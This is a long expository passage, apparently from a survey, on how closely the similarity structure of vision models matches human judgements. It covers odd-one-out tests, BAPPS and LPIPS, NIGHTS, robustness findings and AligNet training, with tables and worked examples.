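Muttenthaler and colleagues compared these arrangements with models using representational similarity analysis. This method makes two lists of the similarity of every pair of images, one according to people and one according to the model, and calculates the correlation between them. For 118 images, each list has 6,903 entries. Because the method compares only similarities, it works even if people's and the model's representations of the images have different numbers of dimensions. They used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how the entries in each list rank by size.

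The invented models with four clusters (cats, dogs, cars and trucks) show what this comparison can detect. Each model has six distances between cluster centres. Spearman's correlation between the original model's distances and the swapped model's is −1, because the closest pairs in one are the furthest apart in the other. The correlation between the original and squeezed models' distances is 0.5, although their label probabilities are identical for every image.

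### Ratings within one kind of object

In *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018) tested finer distinctions, such as those between different animals. They collected six sets of 120 photographs, five of them each restricted to a single domain. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs from the same set on a scale from 0 to 10. Each of the 7,140 pairs in a set received ten ratings, for a total of 428,400 across the six sets.

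They compared the ratings with representations from four ImageNet classifiers, of which VGG came closest to people. They also fitted a weight to each number in the representation. The similarity of images *i* and *j* then becomes

*s*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *w*ₖ *f*ᵢₖ *f*ⱼₖ,

where *f*ᵢₖ is the *k*-th number in the representation of image *i*. A large weight *w*ₖ makes that number count for more. The table gives a measure of how consistent the ratings were between people, and the share of their variance that VGG explained, both in per cent.

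| Image set | Consistency between people | VGG, unweighted | VGG, weighted, new images | VGG, weighted, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 90 | 58 | 74 | 84 |
| Automobiles | 83 | 51 | 58 | 79 |
| Mixed | 70 | 37 | 54 | 72 |
| Furniture | 65 | 19 | 35 | 67 |
| Vegetables | 62 | 27 | 35 | 52 |
| Fruits | 57 | 27 | 36 | 53 |

Without weighting, VGG predicted people's similarity ratings fairly well for animals and poorly for furniture. People's ratings of animals also formed distinct clusters and a sensible family tree, which VGG's representations lacked. Weighting restored most of this structure and brought VGG close to human consistency on new pairs. Part of that gain came from fitting the weights on other pairs that contained the same photographs, since scores were lower for photographs left out of the fitting.

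The weights also depended heavily on the domain. Those learned from animals explained only 2% of the variance for furniture. Peterson and colleagues report much better results from fitting five sets at once and predicting the sixth, which explained 53% to 63% of the variance. These figures are surprisingly high. For fruits, training on the other five sets explained 63% of the variance, although training on other fruit photographs explained only 36%.

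Three of the classifiers made about half as many ImageNet errors as AlexNet or fewer, yet most of the four predicted people's ratings about equally well. Four networks are too few to establish whether accuracy affects how well a network predicts these ratings, but Muttenthaler and colleagues found the same result when they tested many more.

### Odd-one-out accuracy and ImageNet accuracy

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers, networks trained without labels, image-text models such as CLIP, and a very large vision transformer trained on JFT-3B, a private image collection. Across these models, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.099 with odd-one-out accuracy, so it accounted for about 1% of the variance in agreement with people.

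Pooling such different models could hide a relationship that exists within each kind, so the researchers also compared models within narrower groups. Networks with different designs but the same training objective had similar odd-one-out accuracy, even though their ImageNet accuracies differed considerably. The number of parameters made no difference either.

The training objective did affect odd-one-out accuracy, which differed substantially among copies of ResNet-50 trained with different losses. Kornblith and colleagues had found that these losses also separate the classes to different degrees, so neural collapse may be part of the explanation. Among networks trained without labels, SimCLR and MoCo-v2 agreed with people more than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg did, although they did worse on ImageNet. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 learn by bringing altered versions of one image together and pushing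 different images apart, which the other three do not do directly.

A model might contain the information that people use but give it too little weight. To test this, Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced each representation *x* with *Wx*, where *W* is a square matrix learned from people's choices. They fitted *W* to maximize the softmax probability of those choices, with a penalty for large entries, and tested it on images left out of the fitting. In the invented example, such a matrix could undo the squeeze but not the swap.

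The transformation substantially raised the models' agreement with people, but the correlation between agreement and ImageNet accuracy was still only 0.222, accounting for about 5% of the variance. Training data now made a clear difference, with all the image-text models and the JFT-3B model reaching 60% to 61.5% agreement, ahead of models trained on ImageNet alone. VICE, a method that learns a representation of each THINGS object directly from people's choices, scored about 64%, but it never processes the pixels and so cannot handle a new image.

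The image-text models were trained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, but their results differed little. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubted that more data of this kind would close the remaining gap. Variety may still matter, but EcoSet, an image collection designed to make models more human-like, led to lower agreement than ImageNet did.

The arrangement datasets gave similar results. Among ImageNet models, ImageNet accuracy did not predict agreement with people, and among image-text models, those with higher accuracy tended to agree less. The matrices learned from THINGS choices also improved agreement with the arrangements, so they had captured something more general than how people answer odd-one-out questions.

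Agreement also depended on the kind of object, and a single odd-one-out accuracy averages over these differences. Muttenthaler and colleagues used VICE's 45 dimensions, such as one for animals and one for sport, to sort triplets by what made the closest pair similar. Models generally represented food and animals well, but sports equipment and royal objects poorly. On vehicles, before any transformation, some ResNets trained on ImageNet performed best and the image-text models were among the worst.

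ImageNet accuracy was highly correlated with odd-one-out accuracy on another set of triplets, drawn from CIFAR-100. This dataset contains small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into broader superclasses, and the superclasses determined the correct answer for each triplet. More accurate models are therefore better at grouping members of the same broad category. Most THINGS triplets, however, contain objects from unrelated categories, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. A category tree gives little help with these, and people may instead compare the objects' colour, material, use or usual surroundings.

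### Dimensions that many models share

Some parts of a model's similarity structure may be shared with most other models, and others may be unique to it. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, separated the two in 162 models, using 12 photographs of each of the 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs, then gave each photograph a list of 50 non-negative numbers. They chose the numbers so that multiplying two photographs' lists entry by entry and adding the products gave approximately the similarity of the pair. Each of the 50 positions in the list is a dimension, and one might be high for animals and another for red things.

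Each dimension's universality score measures how closely it matched its counterpart in every other model, corrected for chance. People viewed the 64 photographs that scored highest on a dimension and described what these had in common. They found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the highly universal dimensions grouped photographs by kind of object or by meaning.

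A model's average universality had almost no correlation with its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04, across 101 models) but correlated strongly with its accuracy at predicting people's odd-one-out choices (0.76, across all 162). When Mahner and colleagues used only the more universal half of each model's dimensions, the models matched people's choices on 42% of triplets, compared with 37% for the other half. These results agree with those of Muttenthaler and colleagues and suggest that the dimensions a model shares with other models are also the ones it shares with people.

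However, removing a universal dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing a dimension specific to that model. Much of what determines a model's distances therefore has no clear meaning to people and no close counterpart in other models. The shared dimensions may also be less universal than the name implies, because the models were mostly built for tasks that people find useful and the photographs show everyday objects.

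### Asking vision-language models directly

Researchers can ask a vision-language model to rate how similar two images are, instead of calculating distances between its representations. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had several such models rate the similarity of pairs of rock photographs from 1 to 9. The 360 photographs, 12 for each of 30 types of rock, make 64,620 pairs. For a CLIP-type model and ResNet-50, they used distances between representations.

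They converted each model's similarities into an eight-dimensional map that places similar rocks close together. They then aligned the map with human judgements of lightness, grain size, shininess and other properties. As a second test, they used the map to predict how people who had learned ten rock categories sorted 120 of the photographs. They assumed that people compare a rock with remembered examples, and that similarity falls off exponentially with distance on the map.

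| Source of the map | Average correlation with human dimensions | Variance explained in people's sorting |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | – | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 89.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.72 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.76 | 75.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.69 | 74.4% |
| CLIP-type model | 0.65 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 55.0% |

GPT-4o's map predicted people's sorting better than a map made from people's own ratings. Sanders and colleagues attribute this to noise in the human ratings, since most pairs had only one or two. GPT-4o might also have recognised some types of rock and rated rocks of the same type as similar, which would help predict how trained people sorted them. The two measures of human likeness also rank the two models differently. Qwen2.5-VL matched the human dimensions slightly better than GPT-4o did but predicted people's sorting much worse.

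The vision-language models had an advantage over the other two because they received both photographs at once and could compare them directly. Their ratings reflect their judgements, which may not match the distances between their internal representations. Rocks are also a narrow domain, and the models tested are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, asked a different question about a broader range of concepts. They showed people two pairs of words or images and asked which pair was more similar. The 115 participants made 25 choices each. The best text-only model matched people on 69% of the comparisons between words, where guessing gives 50%. Models that handle both images and text matched people on 58.5% to 63.5% of comparisons between images, but on only 51.5% to 56.1% of comparisons that mixed images with words.

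These scores look poor, but the people hardly agreed with one another. In the 161 comparisons judged by exactly two people, the two gave the same answer 52.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement behind error consistency, was 0.056, close to the zero expected by chance. If 62% of people preferred the same pair in every comparison, two people chosen at random would agree with a probability of 0.62² + 0.38², or 53%. A model that always gave the more popular answer would then match an individual's choice only 62% of the time. A likely cause of the low agreement is that the researchers paired words at random, so people often had to decide which of two pairs of unrelated words was more closely related.

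### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

A learned linear transformation improves a model's agreement with people but makes models harder to tell apart. In the invented example, the original and squeezed models could reach the same score after a transformation, even if only the original matched people before it. The transformation is also very flexible. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, such as VGG's, the matrix has nearly 17 million entries, several times the number of responses in the larger THINGS release.

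Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the model with the best score after a transformation is really the one most like the source of the answers. People's representations are unknown, so they let models stand in for people. The simulation had four steps:

1. They fitted a transformation for each of 20 models to 4.5 million THINGS choices, then adjusted its temperature until its answers were as variable as people's.
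2. They picked one of the transformed models and drew artificial odd-one-out choices from its probabilities.
3. They fitted all 20 models to these artificial choices, starting again from the untransformed representations.
4. They checked whether the model that had produced the choices predicted new ones best.

They repeated this 600 times for each of 18 dataset sizes. With a few thousand triplets, the right model ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. It ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 triplets, and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million.

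Reducing every representation to 500 numbers did not improve identification, so differences in the number of adjustable weights were not the main cause of the mistakes. The mistakes were also systematic, and a CLIP version of ResNet-50 was often selected when another model had produced the data. Identification was less reliable for models whose similarity structure had changed a lot when fitted to human data, and for models whose transformed representations varied along many dimensions.

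With 30 models and 4.2 million triplets, Avitan and Golan could not reliably identify even the general type of model that generated the data. The best-fitting model had the same type of training objective as the true one in 73.7% of cases and the same type of architecture in 70.3%. Less flexible transformations made the right model easier to identify but lowered agreement with people's real choices. Using no transformation removes this flexibility but penalises a model that has the right information with the wrong weights.

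The objection is strongest against claims that one model is the most human-like. On the real THINGS choices, several transformed models came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the rest. The objection is weaker against the finding that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to agreement with people, because the correlation was weak both before and after transformation. The effect of the training objective also appeared in untransformed representations. The exact percentages depend on which models are in the simulation, and all 20 had already moved towards people's choices, which made them more alike. But a comparison with real people is harder in one respect, because the true source of their answers is not among the candidate models.

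### What makes a similarity structure appropriate

All these tests treat people's judgements as the right answer, but people do not have one fixed similarity structure. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) cite two psychologists on this point in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*. Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that similarity cannot be a distance, because people's judgements depend on context and on the direction of the comparison. Distance and cosine similarity are the same in both directions, so neither can reproduce the effect of direction. Odd-one-out choices cannot reveal this effect, because the question has no direction. In 1986, Robert Nosofsky showed that distances can predict human judgements very well if each dimension has a weight that changes with the context.

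Suppose a model has one dimension for animals and one for vehicles. A dog is (1, 0), a canoe is (0, 1), and a horse-drawn cart, which includes both, is (0.6, 0.8). If we measure similarity by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If a nearby picture of a deer doubles the weight of the animal dimension, the cart's similarity to the dog rises to 1.2 and the canoe becomes the odd one out. Born and colleagues show a real case with these objects, in which a person who saw the deer chose the canoe as the odd one out.

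Born and colleagues used data from an experiment in which people saw one ImageNet photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like the central one. They made triplets from the two chosen photographs and one unchosen photograph, which counted as the odd one out. They then trained a small network to adjust the similarities according to the central photograph. The table gives odd-one-out accuracy in per cent.

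| Model | Unchanged | Fixed transformation | Adjusted to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| Vision transformer, trained with labels | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |

Some gain from context was inevitable, because the central photograph determined the right answer and the other two versions did not use it. The triplets also assume that the two chosen photographs resemble each other, but nobody asked the participants whether they did. Still, the gains over a fixed transformation were 7 to 10 points, so a model with one fixed set of distances misses a good deal of how people compare things.

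Which objects a model should treat as similar also depends on its purpose. A model for a recycling plant should place a glass bottle closer to a glass jar than to a plastic bottle, even if shoppers would group the two bottles together. An app for mushroom pickers has to place a poisonous species far from an edible one that looks almost the same. In both cases, a model that copied most people's first impressions would perform worse.

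The case for using human judgement as the standard is strongest where people use the results directly, as in image search, because the user decides whether two pictures are alike. Human similarity judgements also predict other behaviour. Peterson and colleagues sorted new photographs into categories using either a network's original similarities or similarities fitted to people's ratings, then asked 40 people to learn each set of categories. People learned the categories based on the fitted similarities more easily. The dimensions that Mahner and colleagues found in many models also suggest that human similarity is more than an arbitrary preference, although the models had learned from photographs that people took and often labelled.

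An average over many people can hide real disagreement. Given the THINGS noise ceiling, even a perfect prediction of the majority would conflict with about a third of individual choices, and some of those may come from people who attended to a different but reasonable property. Human judgements also change with expertise. A geologist and a beginner may group the same rocks differently, and the geologist's grouping is more useful for identifying minerals.

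Agreement with people is therefore a good standard for only some uses. The odd-one-out method works with any source of right answers, as the CIFAR-100 triplets showed. For the recycling plant, the right answer could be the object made of a different material. Each such triplet would have one correct answer, so disagreement between people would no longer limit the best possible score.

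## Measuring similarity between an image and its altered copies

Odd-one-out questions compare different objects, and people answer them largely by what the objects are. Another kind of test uses altered copies of a single image. A person sees a reference image and two altered versions of it, perhaps one blurred and one noisy, and picks the version closer to the reference. The model picks the version whose representation is closer to the reference's. If the reference shows a dog, "dog" is the right label for all three images, so a classification benchmark doesn't test whether a model can tell them apart. People who design image compression need to tell such versions apart, because they want a compressed picture to look the same as the original even though many of its pixel values differ.

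### BAPPS

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected about 484,000 of these choices in a dataset called BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity). The patches are only 64 by 64 pixels, which directs people's attention to edges and textures rather than the subject of the picture. Some alterations are ordinary distortions such as noise, blur, colour shifts, warping and JPEG compression, alone or in pairs. Others come from 96 networks that reconstruct damaged images imperfectly. The test data also include the output of real programs that enlarge pictures, sharpen video, insert new video frames or colour greyscale photographs.

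Five people voted on each test triplet. Let *p* be the share who picked the second version. A model gets *p* points if it picks the second version, 1 − *p* if it picks the first, and 0.5 if its two distances are equal. The average over all triplets, multiplied by 100, is the model's perceptual score, and random guessing gives 50.

If four of the five people pick the second version, a model that also picks it scores 0.8. A randomly chosen person would score 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 on average, because one person in five picks the other version and scores only 0.2. People averaged 73.9 on BAPPS. The noise ceiling is higher because a model can always pick the more popular version.

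Five votes per triplet is also a small sample. Even if people in general were evenly split on a triplet, five of them would divide 4–1 or 5–0 about 38% of the time. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) gives this as one reason methods score lower on BAPPS than on PieAPP, a similar dataset with up to 40 votes per triplet.

People might also compare different features. A red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape, so either could reasonably be chosen as more similar. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a test with a correct answer, in which people saw a patch and its altered copy for one second each and judged whether they were identical. A good distance measure should give small values for pairs that people mistake for identical. Methods that did well on this test also tended to do well on the original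 one, with a correlation of 0.93.

### The LPIPS distance

Zhang and colleagues named their distance LPIPS, for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It uses several layers of a network, whereas most of the similarity measures discussed so far use only one. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run both patches through the network. At each position in the patch, each layer produces a list of numbers, one per filter.
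2. Scale every list to length 1.
3. At each position, subtract one patch's list from the other's, multiply each entry by a weight for its filter, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add the layers together.

As a formula, this is

*d* = Σₗ (1/*N*ₗ) Σᵢ |*w*ₗ ⊙ (*a*ₗᵢ − *b*ₗᵢ)|²,

where *a*ₗᵢ and *b*ₗᵢ are the two patches' scaled lists at position *i* in layer *l*, *N*ₗ is the number of positions, *w*ₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With weights of 1, their squared difference is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Like cosine similarity, the distance ignores a change that only makes a layer's response stronger.

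With all weights set to 1, the distance uses nothing learned from people. The table compares networks used this way with three older formulas: L2, which is the straight-line distance between pixel values, and SSIM and FSIM, which compare local patterns.

| Method | Perceptual score |
|---|---|
| SSIM | 63.1 |
| L2 | 63.2 |
| FSIM | 63.8 |
| Untrained network | 64.3 |
| VGG | 67.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 68.6 |
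| AlexNet | 68.9 |
| People | 73.9 |

Pixel distance understates blur, for instance, because blurring changes pixel values only slightly but is obvious to people. The three trained networks had learned only to classify ImageNet photographs, yet they scored about halfway between the older formulas and people at matching human judgments of similarity. Several networks trained without labels did about as well, but an untrained network was barely better than FSIM.

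Learning the weights from people's choices raised the scores on the output of real programs by another 0.3 to 1.5 points. Retraining the whole network on those choices raised the scores on distortions like those in the training data but lowered them on the output of real programs.

Among networks similar to AlexNet, the perceptual score had a correlation of 0.64 with object classification performance on another dataset. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the better a network's features are for recognising objects, the better they predict similarity judgements. However, VGG has a lower perceptual score than AlexNet in their table, even though it makes far fewer ImageNet errors.

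### Better classifiers with worse scores

ImageNet accuracy was almost unrelated to agreement with people about the similarity of different objects, but for altered copies the relationship changes direction. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) trained 722 ResNets, EfficientNets and vision transformers on ImageNet pictures shrunk to the size of the BAPPS patches. They varied the networks' width and depth, the length of training and several other settings, and measured similarity using the LPIPS distance with all weights set to 1.

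Perceptual scores rose with classification accuracy up to a peak at a fairly low accuracy, then fell as accuracy increased further. A ResNet-18 with 52.0% accuracy scored 68.5, while an EfficientNet with 66.3% accuracy scored 67.2. Among networks with standard settings and accuracies above the peak, the correlation between accuracy and perceptual score was −0.84. Zhang and colleagues may have found a positive relationship in their 2018 study because they tested older, less accurate networks.

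Small networks did well, and so did large ones that had hardly trained. ResNet-6 has only six layers.

| Network | Score after full training | Score at the best stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| ResNet-200 | 67.6 | 69.5 |
| ViT-B/8 | 67.6 | 68.7 |
| ViT-L/4 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

ResNet-50 and ResNet-200 reached their best similarity scores within the first few passes through the training data. ResNets' similarity scores peaked when their classification accuracy was only 15% to 25%, which would make them nearly useless as classifiers. With a slightly different distance measure, a briefly trained ResNet-6 scored 70.2, matching the best network that Zhang and colleagues had trained directly on people's similarity judgments.

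The differences look small because the whole range of scores is narrow. A fully trained ResNet-6 scores 4.8 points above an untrained network, and ResNet-200 loses almost a third of that gain. The same rise and fall appeared on TID2013, an older dataset of full-sized photographs that people rated for visible damage.

Kumar and colleagues tested several possible causes.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
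|---|---|---|
| The distance compares matching positions, which is unfair to shifted patches | Compare summaries of whole patches | Scores rose, but the pattern remained |
| The useful information is in one layer, and the sum hides it | Score each layer separately | Deeper networks did worse even at their best layer |
| Learning 1,000 fine classes damages general features | Train on 50 to 900 classes | The gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 shrank but did not close |
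| Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, distort the representations | Remove them | The pattern remained |
| Better classifiers depend more on fine detail | Filter out fine detail | The networks with high perceptual scores depended on it more |
| Better classifiers react less to distortions | Compare distances to the nearer and farther patches | No link with the perceptual score |

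None of these accounted for the pattern, and Kumar and colleagues left its cause open.

### Ignoring a distortion and registering it

The last result in the table is surprising because there is reason to expect robustness and perceptual similarity to conflict. If a network gives a sharp photograph and all its blurred copies the same representation, blur can never change the label the network assigns. But the distances between those representations are then all zero, so they don't reflect a difference that people notice immediately.

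Suppose a photograph has one slightly blurred copy and one very noisy copy, and everyone picks the blurred copy as closer to the original. Four invented networks could give these distances from the original:

| Network | To the blurred copy | To the noisy copy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers both changes | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ten times less sensitive to both | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Ignores noise only | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
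| Ignores both | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second network is much less sensitive than the first but matches human similarity judgments just as well, because the comparison uses only the order of the distances. The third is completely robust to noise and does not distinguish the ruined copy from the original. Losing sensitivity to one distortion therefore reduces the match with human judgments more here than losing sensitivity to both.

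Kumar and colleagues found evidence of this kind of harm when they added random noise to the training images. As they added more, the perceptual score fell substantially on BAPPS's distorted patches, many of which contain noise.

This can be consistent with their finding that sensitivity to distortions does not explain the scores, because that test used only the average gap between a network's distances to the patches people judged farther and nearer. On two triplets, one network might have gaps of 0.3 and 0.1 and another 0.5 and −0.1. Both average 0.2, but the first network agrees with people twice and the second only once. The test is therefore evidence against a general loss of sensitivity, but it does not rule out an uneven one. The noise experiment does not settle the question either, because the networks in the main study were trained without added noise.

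*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each distortion in TID2013 moved a vision transformer's representation, and compared this with people's ratings of the damage. Larger models agreed less with people, as did models that had seen each training image more often. Altering the training images more strongly also reduced agreement, as the conflict would predict, since such training rewards a model for giving altered copies the same label. Using ten times as many different images made little difference. The researchers describe the effect of repeated training as overfitting, but in Kumar and colleagues' experiments the perceptual score fell while accuracy on new ImageNet images was still rising.

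The conflict is avoidable in principle, because a representation can move far without changing the label, as in the toy model of cats and dogs. A network can also encode a distortion in its early layers and discard that information before the last layer.

Training a network to do more than predict labels may help it keep information about how an image looks. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained one network design with different mixtures of two goals, predicting the label and learning which images are probable, which depends on how they look. Agreement with human similarity judgments in BAPPS was highest for a mixture of the two. Because the design and training images stayed the same, the difference must have come from the mixture of goals, at least for this design.

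Other low-level tests show no trade-off with accuracy. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (2025) compares models with people on simple contrast patterns. Versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP responded much as people do to clearly visible patterns, but differently from people to patterns that people could barely detect. How closely a model matched people appeared unrelated to its performance on higher-level tasks.

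### Changes of pose and layout

BAPPS covers damage to small image patches. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) tests changes that are larger than this but smaller than a change of object, such as a different pose, viewpoint, colour or number of items. The researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 triplets, each containing a reference image and two other versions generated from the same prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category. People picked the version closer to the reference, and the researchers dropped a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed. The final dataset, NIGHTS, has 20,019 triplets, each with at least six unanimous votes.

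Large vision models did better on NIGHTS than LPIPS did. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, agreed with people on about 90% of triplets, and a combination of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP agreed on 90.8%. DreamSim, the same combination after tuning on NIGHTS, reached 96.2%. These figures are far above the BAPPS scores partly because the filter removed every triplet on which people differed. They measure agreement only on the clear cases, not on the other 80,000 triplets.

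A high score on one kind of alteration does not guarantee a high score on another. The 2026 observer model scored 68.8 on BAPPS, ahead of every method in its comparison, but scored below DreamSim on NIGHTS. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that CLIP models trained to resist adversarial perturbations beat DreamSim models on BAPPS without any tuning on similarity judgements, so this kind of robustness can coexist with agreement with people about visible damage. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports that tuning models to match people's judgements of different objects changed their BAPPS results very little. *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics* (2024), which combines BAPPS, NIGHTS and other tests, finds that models specialised for one task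 generally do worse than general-purpose models on other tasks.

NIGHTS discards ambiguous triplets. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, kept them and told people which aspect to compare. For example, of three pictures of a cow statue, two may match in colour while a different two match in pose. For each of 24,342 generated triplets, people picked the odd one out separately for aspects such as colour, pose, lighting and background, giving more than a million answers in total.

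Wang and colleagues asked leading vision-language models, including versions of GPT and Gemini, the same questions and found that the models fell considerably short of the human consensus. Part of this shortfall comes from the study's design, because the researchers avoided triplets with differences so large that leading models would easily match people. Tuning a vision-language model on the human answers made the gap much smaller. The tuned model also beat the others on pictures from 17 image-processing programs that had supplied none of its training data, so it had learned more than the quirks of the generated triplets.

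## Whether human-like similarity and robustness go together

If robustness and human-like similarity always changed together, a test of one could stand in for the other. Some researchers look for this link by comparing many existing models. This can reveal a correlation but not its cause, because better training may improve both. Others change how a model trains and then measure both properties, which shows the effect of the change. When the change adds human judgements to the training, attributing a gain to those judgements also requires a control model that had the same extra training without them.

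### Agreement with people across 491 models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, start from information theory. A teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the dog than to the truck?" The student interprets the answers using its own representations, which contradict the teacher's on a share ε of such questions. The effect is like a telephone line that flips each yes or no with probability ε, so each answer carries only

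*C* = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

useful bits. With ε = 0.1, *C* is 0.53, and the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as it would without any disagreement. With ε = 0.5, the answers carry no information. With ε = 0.9, *C* is 0.53 again, because the student can simply reverse every answer. Learning from a few examples should therefore be easiest for models that agree with people very often or very rarely, which gives a U-shaped curve.

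One study measured how closely 491 ImageNet models agreed with people about which images are similar, using ratings that Peterson and colleagues had collected for six sets of photographs. The researchers then fitted new classifiers to each model's representations, using 1 to 80 examples per CIFAR-100 class. The models that agreed most with people did far better than those with intermediate agreement, and so, to a lesser extent, did the models that agreed least. Closer agreement also went with higher accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, even after the researchers corrected for ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

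The theory probably doesn't explain the whole curve. Reversing the answers helps only if a model's answers disagree with people's more than half the time, and ordinary networks' similarities mostly correlate positively with people's, so the least human-like models may have done well for some other reason. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that agreement with people is often sufficient for robustness and for learning from few examples, but not necessary. "Sufficient" is too strong for a correlation, since even after correcting for accuracy, the models still differ in design and training method, which could affect the results.

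### How AligNet works

The obvious way to make a model more human-like is to fine-tune it on the millions of odd-one-out choices in THINGS. However, those choices cover only 1,854 photographs. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain that powerful models quickly overfit so few images and forget earlier skills. Their team, led by Lukas Muttenthaler, used the human choices to generate a much larger dataset called AligNet. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in November 2025, describes the method:

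1. Fit a teacher. The researchers kept the weights of SigLIP-So400m, a large image-text model, fixed and learned a linear transformation of its representations from the THINGS choices. They used estimated probabilities as targets, so the teacher also learned how divided people were. Its odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the noise ceiling.
2. Label new triplets. They sorted the ImageNet training images into clusters using the teacher's representations and drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave each pair in a triplet a probability of being the most similar.
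3. Train students. They fine-tuned other models to match the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The loss for one triplet is Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the teacher's probability for a pair, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over the three pairs. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the loss is 0.20. Both give the same pair the highest probability, but the student must still raise its probability for that pair to match the teacher's.

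Fine-tuning directly on THINGS gave worse results than AligNet, even on THINGS. It also usually made models worse at learning ImageNet classes from one example.

### Three levels of similarity

The researchers also collected a new test called Levels, in which 473 people made odd-one-out choices about ImageNet photographs. It has three kinds of triplet:

- Coarse triplets show three different categories.
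- Fine triplets show three images from the same category.
- Category-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another.

People were slowest on coarse triplets, with a median response time of 3.25 seconds, compared with 2.04 seconds for category-boundary triplets. Five people judged each triplet, and a model's score is how often it picks the majority's choice. The table gives scores in per cent for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels (ViT-B) and for DINOv2, trained without labels. The "unaligned teacher" control omits the fitting to human choices. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

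| Triplets | Model | Original | Unaligned teacher | AligNet | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | ViT-B | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 61.9 |
| Coarse | DINOv2 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine | ViT-B | 46.0 | 57.0 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| Fine | DINOv2 | 57.7 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 65.9 |
| Boundary | ViT-B | 88.7 | 91.7 | 94.0 | 89.2 |
| Boundary | DINOv2 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 93.5 | 89.2 |

Some AligNet scores are higher than the human figure because a model can always give the popular answer.

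The original ViT-B did well on category-boundary triplets, which resemble the classification task it was trained on, but barely better than guessing on coarse triplets. The gap was even wider for ViT-L, a larger classifier, which scored 93.7% on category-boundary triplets and 35.5% on coarse ones. These networks had learned from labels which images share a category, but very little about which categories are alike. In the original ViT-B, for example, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with a similar colour, texture or background. After AligNet training, they moved closer to other animals.

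AligNet training also made the student models' uncertainty track people's response times more closely. On coarse triplets, the correlation between the two rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

### Few examples and shifted images

To test whether the new similarity structure was useful, the AligNet researchers froze each network and fitted a new final layer for each task. With one labelled image per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. DINOv2's accuracy at recognising pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its original value. With ten images per class, the average gain was 2.4 percentage points for a small ImageNet classifier, 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L.

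BREEDS is a group of four datasets for testing distribution shift, in which the training and test images show different members of the same category. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. AligNet training improved every model on all four datasets.

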